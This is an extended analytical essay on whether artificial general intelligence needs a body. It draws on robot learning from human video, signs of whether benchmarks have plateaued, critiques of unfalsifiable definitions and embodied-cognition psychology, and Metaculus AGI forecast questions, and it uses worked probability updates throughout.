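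The 80 per cent result at shirt folding shows that software can now match skilled people controlling a robot remotely. But both the software and the people were using simple grippers with two flat fingers, so the result is weak evidence of how soon a robot will match a human hand. Brooks argued in 2025 that dexterity depends on touch, which ordinary video doesn't record. Figure's newest robot can feel forces as small as three grams at its fingertips, but the people filming themselves for Index can't pass on what they feel. If Brooks is right, robots that learn mostly from video should keep improving at handling toys, towels and bedding but struggle to thread a needle or do up small buttons.

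### How much sooner AGI could come

Good home robots are about as likely whether or not general intelligence needs a body, so these successes should barely change anyone's belief that it does. They can still make the expected date of AGI earlier, because they shorten the wait if a body is needed.

In the earlier example, the researcher gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 if it needs a body, and would have raised that to 50 per cent if robots coped reliably with homes they had never entered. Helix 2.5 isn't reliable, but it is a large improvement on 8 per cent. If she raised her 20 per cent halfway, to 35 per cent, her overall forecast would rise from 50 to 56 per cent. If she had already seen software fail the reasoning test and thought it 82 per cent likely that AGI needs a body, the same change would raise her overall forecast from 29 to 41 per cent.

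A forecaster should change her dates only to the extent that the result surprised her. π0.5 worked in three unfamiliar homes in 2025, so a trial in more homes was a natural next step, and someone who expected it by late 2026 has little reason to change any date. Someone who agreed with Brooks that such a demonstration was barely possible in 2026 should change their dates more.

The size of the change also depends on why a body is supposed to be necessary. If AGI has to do physical work such as cooking, nursing and laying pipes, three household chores are a small part of that. If AGI needs a body in order to learn, a robot needs only enough contact with the world to learn from, and one that fails nearly half its chores still gets plenty. Better robots would make that experience cheaper to collect, since nobody would have to stand by and reset the room.

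### Learning from other people's movements

How these robots learned matters more to the necessity claim than how well they performed. Helix 2.5 learned more from watching than the learning reading would suggest. Trained only on the three chores, it finished 8 per cent of its attempts, and after watching videos of people it finished 56 per cent. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9 per cent of the video collection, Index.

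The comparison does not show how much a robot can learn from watching alone, because both versions also trained on the chores. Figure reports in *Project Go-Big* that its robots learned to find their way through cluttered real-world spaces using only video filmed from people's own viewpoint. Finding a path is easier to learn by watching than folding a towel, because it needs much less control of force and grip.

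Other results suggest that a robot may need some experience of its own before it can learn from recordings of people. Physical Intelligence compared how its models represent human and robot recordings. In models trained on little or no robot data, the two representations were quite different. As the researchers added more varied robot data, the representations became similar, even though the human videos stayed the same. Training on robot data seems to have taught the model to treat a human hand and a gripper as doing the same thing.

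Helix 2.5 learned in the opposite order. It started with random settings and watched people before training on the chores, and it still gained a great deal. Because the two companies used different methods and different amounts of video, it is unclear whether robot experience is necessary or whether enough video can replace it. Neither company's robots had to discover everything for themselves. π0.5 learned mostly from other machines and the web, and π0.7 folded shirts using arms that had not folded any before.

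These results are weaker evidence that video can replace experience because they took so much video. Index takes in 35 minutes of video a second, or about 50,000 hours a day, which is roughly three times the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a child has been awake by the age of four. Figure discards some of it, but a child still learns to handle unfamiliar objects from far less. That may be because she acts, or because she inherited a brain that evolved for acting. Either way, the comparison suggests that a body makes learning more efficient, which is a weaker claim than that a body makes learning possible.

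Physical skill is also very different from general intelligence. Nobody tested whether watching Index improved Helix 2.5 at anything except controlling a robot. The researcher might put the chance of such a large gain from other people's videos at 55 per cent if general intelligence needs a body and 65 per cent if it doesn't. Her confidence that it needs a body would then fall from 40 to 36 per cent. Together with the shorter wait, this would raise her forecast for AGI by 2035 from 50 to 57 per cent, with six of the seven points coming from the shorter wait.

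Figure's next models could provide stronger evidence if the company adds video while keeping the amount of chore data fixed. If success in unfamiliar homes kept rising towards 90 per cent, it would be harder to argue that physical understanding has to come from the learner's own movements. If success stalled until the robots had more practice of their own, that argument would gain some support, at least for physical skills.

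## Whether progress without a body has levelled off

If general intelligence needs a body, software without one should stop improving before reaching it, however much computing power its makers add. A plateau is a lasting halt in improvement while training resources keep growing. Nobody who expects a plateau has said when it will come, so its absence so far is only weak evidence against their view. A plateau would be stronger evidence in its favour, but it is easy to confuse with scores levelling off because a test has no harder questions left.

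### A plateau and a used-up test

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains the confusion with a statistical model. It gives each AI system one number for capability, and each test a difficulty and a slope. Scores then follow an S-shaped curve, for which the usual formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If the slope is one and each new system is one unit more capable than the last, starting three units below the test's difficulty, the scores run 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. Capability rises at a constant rate, but a chart of the scores shows a spurt followed by a stall. Scores near zero are as uninformative as scores near 100 per cent, because weak systems fail almost everything even when some are better than others. A real plateau would therefore show up as scores stuck in the middle of their range, on several tests at once, while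 companies kept spending more on training.

FrontierMath Tier 4 now has almost no room left to measure progress. Its problems take a specialist hours or days each, and when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 the best score was about 5 per cent, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 19 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had solved 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, or 97.6 per cent.

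Some of that rise came from changes to the test. From November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as many tokens. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision in June 2026 corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Scores from before and after that revision are not strictly comparable, and some of the jump from 38 to 88 per cent must be due to it. But models also improved a great deal on each version separately. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rise. OpenAI funded the test and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original version, yet GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25 per cent of those, compared with 55 per cent of the ones OpenAI had never seen.

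Tier 4 scores will look flat from now on, whether or not models keep improving. Epoch AI had already built a harder test from 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent, and that four other leading models solved none, so the results don't show which of those four is better. The score also depends on how much is spent. Astra solved five problems with larger budgets and repeated attempts, which raised the total cost from about $20,000 to over $220,000.

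Models still have some room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. The best score was 8 per cent when the exam was published in January 2025. The next month, Fortune (2025) reported that a new OpenAI research agent had scored nearly three times the previous leaders' result of about 9 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2 per cent for November 2026. Part of the gain comes from tools such as web search, which that model could use and the early ones could not.

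The scores in between rose little over the summer of 2026, before Fable 5.2 added nine points in one release. With tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8 per cent in June, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 65.0 per cent later that summer. GPT-6 Astra, which did so well at mathematics, scored only 57.2 per cent. Someone who drew the chart in September might have wrongly concluded that progress had stopped at about two thirds.

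OpenAI's measurements of its own research agents are better evidence, because the scores are in the middle of the range, where a plateau would be visible. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents complete, without help, research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking on training runs, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The figures show no sign of a halt, although they cover only seven months and OpenAI chose the tasks and graded itself.

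Other evaluators report the opposite problem, that their tests are becoming too easy to measure the best models. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80 per cent of METR's tasks, so the upper limit of its estimate became very high. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

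Epoch AI combined about 40 tests to place some 200 models on a single scale, and in simulations the method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. By September 2026 Astra led the resulting index with 166 points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. However, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step on such a scale depends on modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. An apparent slowdown or speed-up on the index could therefore be an artefact of those assumptions. The index is more useful for showing that newer models still beat older ones than for showing by how much.

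### The slowdown reports of late 2024

People have already announced one plateau. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the phase in which a model learns by predicting enormous quantities of text. Sutskever attributed the plateau mainly to a lack of new data, since computing power was growing but the internet was not.

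The reports seem to have been right about pretraining at the time, but they were a poor guide to what came next. OpenAI had already released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. In December it announced a successor, o3, and said that it had solved 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems then available, up from a previous best of about 2 per cent. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that "AI has hit a wall, and smashed it through", as *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* recounts. OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI may have used more computing power than Epoch AI's own evaluations did, or a different subset of the problems.

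OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by as much as the leading models gained in an average year. Pretraining was not finished either, since OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The slowdown ended when a new method had models practise on problems whose answers a computer could check, which required no robot. Anyone who read the reports in November 2024 as a sign that software needed a body would have mistaken the limits of one training method for the effects of lacking a body.

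### Why nobody can see a text-only plateau

LeCun's prediction is about text, so only a plateau in text-only models would confirm it. In 2025 the text-only DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, which accepts images, both scored about 9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. That August OpenAI released the text-only GPT-OSS-120B, which it said came close to the multimodal o4-mini on the main reasoning tests. In December DeepSeek said that its text-only V3.2 reasoned about as well as GPT-5. The last two comparisons come from companies selling or promoting the models, and tests made mostly of words suit text-only models. Even so, there was no sign in 2025 that text-only models had stalled while multimodal ones moved on.

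Since then the comparison has largely disappeared. The strongest models of 2026 accept images, including Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whose inputs *Behold Mythos!* lists as text and images. Customers want models that can read charts and operate a computer screen, so companies have little reason to spend their largest training budgets on text alone. If the best text-only model of 2027 turned out to be far behind, the most likely reason would be that its makers had fewer chips. The public record would therefore look much the same whether or not LeCun is right about the limits of text. Testing his claim would require a large company to train a matched pair, as Wu and colleagues did with small models.

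Multimodal models learn from more than text but still have no body, so their progress bears on the claim that artificial general intelligence needs one, at least for now. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 made "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". If developers start training their general models on robot data to improve such results, later gains will no longer show what software can learn without a body.

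### Other things that could stop progress

If the middle-range scores went flat for a year or two, a missing body would be one of several possible causes, and each would produce different evidence.

| Cause of the halt | Abilities that would stop improving | What would restart progress |
|---|---|---|
| Data has run out | Those that depend on the scarce data | More data of the same kind, including artificial data |
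| Too little computing power | Nearly all, first at companies short of chips | More chips or more efficient software |
| Too little money | Nearly all, once training runs stop growing | New investment |
| A training method has reached its limit | Those the method was teaching | Another method, even with the same data |
| Lack of a body | Those that depend on contact with the physical world | Data from acting, where as much video or text has failed |

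Shortages of chips and money are the easiest explanations for a plateau to rule out, since a plateau by definition happens while resources grow. Shortages would probably only slow progress anyway. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that better software cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year, so models could keep improving for some time on existing chips.

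Of the possible causes of a halt, a shortage of data is the easiest to mistake for the lack of a body. The web contains plenty of proofs and programs but few careful accounts of how a wet plate slips out of someone's hand. That shortage would hold back physical abilities while mathematics kept improving quickly, and more computing power would not help. So three signs of a missing body could all come from missing information: the halt affects only certain abilities, more computing power doesn't end it, and neither do new training methods. Only the last sign, which kind of new data ends the halt, separates the two explanations. If a large amount of new video ended it, the models had lacked information. If video failed and an equal amount of data from a model's own actions succeeded, that would be the best evidence yet that a system needs a body to learn.

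The researcher in the earlier example might think that this whole pattern has a 30 per cent chance of appearing by the end of 2030 if the necessity claim is true, and a 3 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing it would raise her belief in the claim from 40 to 87 per cent, and not seeing it by then would lower her belief to 32 per cent. The 30 per cent is fairly low because, even if the claim is true, the halt could still be years away, or companies might add robot data before anyone noticed it.

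### Spatial and physical reasoning today

Models are weaker at spatial reasoning than at reasoning in words. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham describes a test his colleagues improvised with a piece of IKEA furniture. They laid out and labelled the parts, gave AI systems the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got around 40 per cent right in the spring of 2026. The team had no proper human baseline, but people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

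Some everyday mistakes from the same period also seem to come from a lack of physical experience. When asked how to get to a nearby car wash, some models recommended walking, which would leave the car behind. Burnham compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases, which come from answering too quickly, and thinks they are becoming harder to find. On SimpleBench, a test built around such questions, models' scores rose close to the human average in about a year and a half.

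*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) analysed 52 reasoning tests and found that by March at least one family of models had passed 80 per cent on 27 of them. Of the other 25, only two dated from before 2023, and both (ActivityNet and EgoSchema) test the understanding of video. This is a further hint that a body may matter, since people who believe in embodiment would expect the oldest unsolved tests to be of this kind. But the other 23 were newer, and tests of programming and tool use, which have nothing to do with bodies, were among the hardest.

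Progress without a body has been fast since the spring. Slow progress would have been a reason for concern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93 per cent at locating things on a computer screen, compared with 77 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. On a test of computer-aided design, Astra scored 96 and Sol 83. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, where a perfect transcription scores one, Astra scored 0.84 and Sol 0.19. All of these tasks are closer to reading than to handling things, so someone who believes general intelligence needs a body can discount the gains.

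ARC-AGI-3 is harder to discount. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules by acting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software, which also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Both scores are far above Sol's. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels, by condensing each environment into a set of logical rules. The game worlds are far simpler than a kitchen, but Spiegel's shortcuts should have failed in them.

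The models' trouble with Sreekumar and Boddeti's altered collisions comes closest to a failure that survived new methods. The models of 2025 could not pick up the altered physics even when they were asked to reason step by step or given extra training on the task. That looked like the beginning of the pattern in the table, but the *ICLWorld* results suggest that the strongest models of 2026 may have overcome the weakness. Running those models on the same altered collisions would be one of the more useful checks available and would cost little.

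The evidence so far fits a lag better than a plateau. Burnham says that visual and spatial reasoning is "still growing rapidly, but from a lower base", though he stresses that this is his impression. A lag would be expected if companies had concentrated on text, code and mathematics first, but also in the years before a plateau caused by the lack of a body. We could distinguish these explanations only if scores stopped rising. Private tests like the IKEA one would show that sooner than public ones, provided that somebody repeats them every year and keeps the questions out of training data.

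### How long a real halt would last

Many people reason that if language models cannot become AGI, then AGI is far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the second half of that sentence. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for a years will probably last about a years more. In its usual form, the chance that the wait ends within the next t years is

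t / (a + t)

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old. Judging by that age alone, the chance of an equally important invention is 3/12, or 25 per cent, within three years and 50 per cent within nine. Modern deep learning, the wider approach to which transformers belong, dates from about 2010, so the chance of a replacement for it within five years is roughly 25 per cent.

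The essay adds that a new method would spread faster than the transformer did. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building up to large scale, and the chips are now in place. If scaling stopped, companies would try the ideas they had in reserve, and after a few months progress would resume from where it had stopped, much as happened at the end of 2024.

Lindy's law is a crude tool, and the essay's own list of milestones shows how long the wait for the next one can be, with 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The essay treats the law as an upper limit on the wait because there are far more researchers and chips now. But a missing body would be unusually hard to replace. A company can run a new training algorithm on existing chips the same week, whereas data from robots accumulates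 only as fast as robots move. Simulators would remove that limit if they were realistic enough, but how realistic they have to be is unknown.

The researcher gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 if it needs a body, and the argument is compatible with that forecast. By the Lindy formula, an invention as important as the transformer has a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2032. If half of such inventions solved the problem of learning from a body, and did so quickly enough to produce AGI within three more years, the chance of AGI by 2035 would also be 20 per cent. People who put that chance close to zero should raise their estimates in light of the argument.

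## Wordings of the claim that no observation could contradict

No observation can contradict the claim that AGI needs a body if its defenders can change what they mean by "AGI", "needs" or "body". Few do this deliberately. They start with loose definitions and tighten them only when a result seems to contradict the claim. The claim may still be true, but it can't help anyone forecast AGI, because it is compatible with every date.

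### AGI that includes physical work by definition

Tan and Jaiswal point out that AGI has no accepted equivalent of a driving test, so recognising one would take subjective agreement among leading figures in the field. They think neither superhuman skill at difficult intellectual tasks nor wide factual knowledge would be enough to persuade those people, though good results on written tests of common sense would convince some. The most convincing evidence, in their view, would be a system that learned and performed a broad range of tasks in the real world over a long period.

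This is the basis of their prediction that most "discerning" researchers would stay unconvinced until a system had spent a long time controlling a robot. The word "discerning" makes the prediction hard to refute. The San Diego group concluded that current language models are AGI without requiring them to control a robot, but a supporter of the prediction can reply that these academics, and anyone who agrees with them, are not discerning. Philosophers call this move "no true Scotsman", after a man who insists that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, when shown one who did, says that he was no true Scotsman.

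One of their arguments that AGI needs a body has a similar weakness. They think general-purpose robots are probably the most common application driving interest in AGI, and that AGI would mean much less without broad physical ability. This is the physical-work reading, which makes a body necessary only by definition. They answer the objection that steering and grasping belong to robotics, not intelligence, by saying that one could exclude vision and language in the same way, until only abstract reasoning was left. That is a reasonable point about definitions, but no experiment could test it.

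Their essay also makes an argument that evidence could contradict. They say that even an abstract plan has to be feasible, and that a system can't plan a route unless it understands things like overhead clearance and how much weight a floor will bear. Tests could show whether a system without a body can learn such things well enough.

### Paper problems and house cats

In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that AI now beats most people at most problems that can be solved on paper. Yann LeCun countered that no robot is as smart as a house cat.

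Both statements can be true. A cat would score zero on Wilson's problems, and a model running on a server can't attempt the things a cat does well. AI is close to general intelligence, or already has it without a body, if the term means solving problems on paper, but it is far behind if the term means getting around a strange house and catching something that runs away. Choosing one of these definitions therefore decides who won the exchange before anyone looks at the evidence.

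Each statement could be made testable. Wilson's would need a fair sample of problems and people, since "most problems" could mean only exam questions or could include writing a good novel. LeCun's would need a way to separate intelligence from athletic ability, because a robot that can't jump onto a fridge may just have weak motors.

LeCun's remark doesn't meet a standard he helped to write. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with three other researchers, holds that a goal for AI must be feasible, consistent and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. The four prefer to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. That measure would make the comparison with cats testable, since someone could count how many attempts a cat and a robot each need to learn to open the same latch.

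The paper also weakens any link between the cat and general intelligence. It argues that human intelligence is not general, because evolution specialised people in surviving in the physical world. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, seems good at chess only in comparison with other people, and any modern chess program beats him easily. By the same reasoning, a system that is worse than a cat at what cats evolved to do lacks one specialism, which doesn't show that it lacks generality. LeCun can accept this, since he thinks researchers should drop AGI as a goal, but then his remark doesn't support the claim that AGI needs a body.

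It would be a mistake to count LeCun as a supporter of the claim that general intelligence needs a body. Tan and Jaiswal noted in 2023 that his work on world models made little or no mention of embodiment as a requirement. Days after the exchange with Wilson, LeCun told the RAISE summit that large language models are a dead end, as Dina reports. That claim is about a type of model, and it will be testable once someone lists what such models will never do.

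### What can count as a body

Tan and Jaiswal define embodiment as engagement with "a physical or virtual environment" through sensing and movement, in a way that mirrors how people experience the world, so a simulated body counts. But they also say that people generally don't think of video-game worlds as embodied, although the characters in them obey the game's own laws of physics. They don't explain how a good simulator differs from a game. If a system that had practised on thousands of games became an AGI, someone who believes AGI needs a body could cite the essay to say that the games had given it one, and an opponent could cite the same essay to say that they had not.

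Paolo and colleagues' definition covers a router. It also seems to cover a chatbot that remembers its users, since the chatbot receives text, acts by replying and learns from the responses. If a proof checker can also be a body, then so can anything that exchanges signals with a computer. "AGI needs a body" then means only that an AGI must be connected to something, which nobody disputes.

The word "body" loses its content if people decide after each success that whatever the system was connected to was its body. Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint about the word "stimulus" in a 1959 review of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, writing that it "has lost all objectivity in this usage". In the 1950s Skinner had tried to explain what people say as responses to stimuli. On his account, a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky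 pointed out that the person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. Skinner could always have credited some other property with producing that remark, so no remark could count against him.

Supporters of the claim that general intelligence needs a body can make it testable by saying in advance what does not count as a body. If they agree that a language model with a web browser and a proof checker has no body, then the claim would be false if such a system achieved general intelligence.

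### The same dispute in psychology

Chomsky's review comes up in a more recent quarrel about embodied cognition, a family of theories that tie human thought closely to the body. Even its supporters complain about the term. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, wrote that embodiment "immediately came to mean six different things". (This Wilson is the psychologist Andrew D. Wilson, not the machine-learning researcher.)

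In *The poverty of embodied cognition*, Goldinger, Papesh and colleagues (2016) describe a young woman's ordinary morning. She remembers an early meeting, walks her dog, wonders about an unfamiliar car and chooses her clothes while a song runs through her head. They argue that the principles of embodied cognition explain none of this, and that those principles are borrowed from elsewhere, too vague to build models on, trivially true and occasionally nonsensical.

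The charge of triviality applies most directly to AI. Everyone agrees that a person can't think without a living body, or see a cup without pointing her eyes at it. To be testable, a theory has to add something to this, such as the proposal that people understand a sentence about handing over a salami by simulating the action. Goldinger and colleagues accept that some problems suit an embodied explanation. An outfielder can reach a fly ball by running so that it seems to move at a constant speed, without calculating where it will land. But they think it would be very hard to remember that Bill Murray starred in *Groundhog Day* without some stored record of the film.

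In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, Lawrence Barsalou says that most researchers in his tradition consider embodiment "far from sufficient" for explaining cognition and think it may be irrelevant to much of it. He says that the body and the senses contribute to thinking, and that his approach complements the standard theories. He had long held this view, and he objects that critics keep crediting him with a stronger one. But the label "embodiment" also covers Wilson and Golonka's much bolder view that skilled movement can replace mental representations. A reader could easily conclude that psychology has shown the body to be essential, when Barsalou claims only that it contributes.

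A colleague of Goldinger's wrote another reply, the Psychonomic Society's *The poverty of the disembodiment of embodied cognition*. He thinks the critics made a category error, because embodied cognition is about where thinking occurs, not how to measure or model it. But a theory that is only about location predicts nothing about what people can do, so no behaviour could contradict it. His best evidence comes from an experiment that might have come out differently. People can become worse at recognising emotional expressions when researchers stop them from mimicking the faces they are looking at.

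*On "The poverty of embodied cognition" (Goldinger et al, in press)* (2016), a blog post by a researcher in the field, concedes that much of the work amounts to "a nice verbal description and some fancy words". It denies that this vagueness is unavoidable and lists formal models that make testable predictions, including Esther Thelen and Linda Smith's model of why babies keep searching a toy's old hiding place. It also blames critics' "lack of imagination" for the complaint that nobody can see how embodiment would explain some topic.

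In a commentary on *The poverty of embodied cognition*, Wołoszyn and Hohol (2017) accept that embodied cognition can't be falsified. They argue that this isn't a defect, because embodied cognition is a research programme and not a single theory. As the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos used the term, a research programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members don't test, surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses that they test, adjust and replace. The programme is progressive if these changes keep leading to new discoveries, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

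As evidence of progress, Wołoszyn and Hohol point to arithmetic, which might seem the kind of thinking least dependent on a body. When people who read from left to right judge whether a number is odd or even, they answer faster with the left hand if the number is small and with the right hand if it is large. How educated adults learned to count on their fingers also affects their mental arithmetic. These findings show that the body influences human arithmetic, which is compatible with a machine doing arithmetic, or proving the Riemann hypothesis, without any such influence.

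Supporters of the necessity claim could borrow this defence and treat the need for a body as their hard core. They would then have to accept being judged by their record of predictions, which is mixed so far. Harnad's expectation that a computer on its own would do badly in conversations about everyday experience has failed, but the expectation that language models would lag in spatial reasoning has held up, though the gap may be closing. Lakatos's scheme also sets no time limit for a degenerating programme to recover, and a forecaster cannot wait indefinitely to decide.

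### "Helpful" and "real understanding"

People arguing about AI can shift from claiming that a body is necessary to claiming that it is helpful without noticing. Someone who began with the first claim could end up agreeing with Ma and Narayanan, who consider a body useful in practice but not necessary. If a body is only helpful, developers can make up for its absence with more data or computing power, though AGI might come a few years later, whereas no amount of either can replace a body that is necessary.

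Replacing "intelligence" with "real understanding" can also make the claim impossible to contradict. When language models did well in the conversations that Harnad had expected them to fail, he answered that they still don't understand. Fellous and colleagues' distinction between "simulated" and "actual" general intelligence allows the same substitution. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* sets such objections aside because they offer "no falsifiable test for engineering progress". Harnad may still be right that something is missing, but if it doesn't affect what a system can do, it won't affect when software matches people at their work.

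Doubts about AI's successes can be testable. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the proof does not mean AGI has arrived, because a brilliant mathematician guided the work and an AGI would not have needed him. If a model proves something equally hard without guidance, Marcus will have to drop or replace this objection.

Loose wording can distort a forecast even when nobody is being evasive. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example finds that her 40 per cent belief that AGI needs a body combines two versions of the claim. She gives 25 points to a strict version, on which software with no robot or simulated body in its training can't become an AGI, and 15 to a loose version, on which any connection to the world is enough. The loose version predicts the same test results as the view that no body is needed, so only the strict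 version becomes less likely when software passes tests. The table uses her earlier estimates that each pass is 30 per cent likely on the strict version and 90 per cent likely otherwise.

| Belief | At the start | After one pass | After five independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict version | 25% | 10% | under 1% |
| Loose version | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| No body needed | 60% | 72% | 80% |

After five passes she would still say there was a 20 per cent chance that AGI needs a body, and later passes could not lower it much further. Her original forecast for AGI by 2035 was also too low. The loose version of the claim doesn't delay AGI, so she should have applied her 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2035 only to the strict version, and 70 per cent to everything else. That gives an overall chance of 58 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent she stated.

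### When reinterpreting a forecast is fair

Sometimes the world changes in a way that a prediction's wording didn't anticipate, and someone has to interpret it. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) publicly grades his old predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. About 18 months earlier he had added the grade "hemming and hawing", for cases in which something he expected to take much longer appears to have happened, but is not what everyone had been promised.

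Waymo's taxis are one of his examples. The industry had promised cars that drove themselves, but people support Waymo's cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. Flying cars are another example. In 2018 the phrase meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly, but companies now apply it to electric helicopters with no wheels.

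Both reinterpretations help Brooks, who had predicted that these things would take a long time. His reinterpretation of "flying car" is easy to defend, since anyone can check what the phrase used to mean. The taxi case is less clear, because he wrote "driverless" in his 2018 prediction without mentioning remote helpers. Readers partly have to take his word that he meant "really driverless".

He is more convincing when he reinterprets a forecast against his own interest, and doing so earns him some trust when he tightens a condition. He had said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote helpers, which makes the forecast easier to break, although he still excludes cars with a safety driver in a front seat. He still considers the forecast safe. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026,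 so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

Brooks has also made a claim similar to LeCun's remark about cats, but with a date, predicting that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Whether a robot seems so depends heavily on who is judging, but the date means the prediction can fail.

The claim that AGI needs a body will probably need a category for undecided cases. Suppose a system becomes an AGI after training on text, video and a few thousand hours of robot recordings. Supporters would call the recordings essential and opponents would call them trivial, and neither side has said beforehand how much robot data counts as learning through a body. The fair course would be to record the case as undecided and train the system again without the recordings.

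### What the forecasting questions measure

Forecasting platforms have to write down their criteria in advance because someone eventually has to declare the answer. Metaculus has two questions about AGI. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), asked for one system that could pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the maths section of an American university entrance exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Software could do all of this without a robot.

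The harder question, Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), includes a physical task. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. It must also do well on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions using suitable robot hardware. Manifold's prediction market of the same name reuses these criteria.

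That last condition builds the physical-work reading into the question. A disembodied system that outdid everyone at every mental task would leave the question unresolved until somebody connected it to capable robotic arms. A system could also meet every condition while few people were willing to call it AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the Metaculus question would prove too easy, though the market is tiny.

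The median forecasts for both questions moved a good deal in 2026.

| When the forecast was made | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for general AI had shifted before. It was April 2030 in early 2025, and Longterm Wiki recorded it as April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March. After the date fell in the summer of 2026, the middle half of the forecasts on Metaculus ran from March 2028 to October 2036, compared with March 2029 to June 2041 in its June figures.

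The gap between the two questions shrank from more than five and a half years in October 2025 to just over three in July 2026. The harder question also has a much stricter Turing test, so the gap doesn't measure only how much time forecasters expect robots to need. Its shrinking may not reflect more confidence in robots either, because a median doesn't show which criteria people changed their minds about. A separate question about the model car would show whether forecasts for that task had changed.

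The expert panel that Lee describes required no physical tasks, yet its median forecast was 2050, about 17 years later than the date Metaculus forecasters were giving at the time for a system that had to build a car. This is probably because the panel set a much higher standard, which only a system better than most experts could meet. The level of skill required can therefore affect a forecast more than whether the tasks are physical. The panel's date also doesn't show whether its members think AGI needs a body. A survey could ask them directly whether they expect the first system that meets the definition to have learned from a robot or a simulated body.

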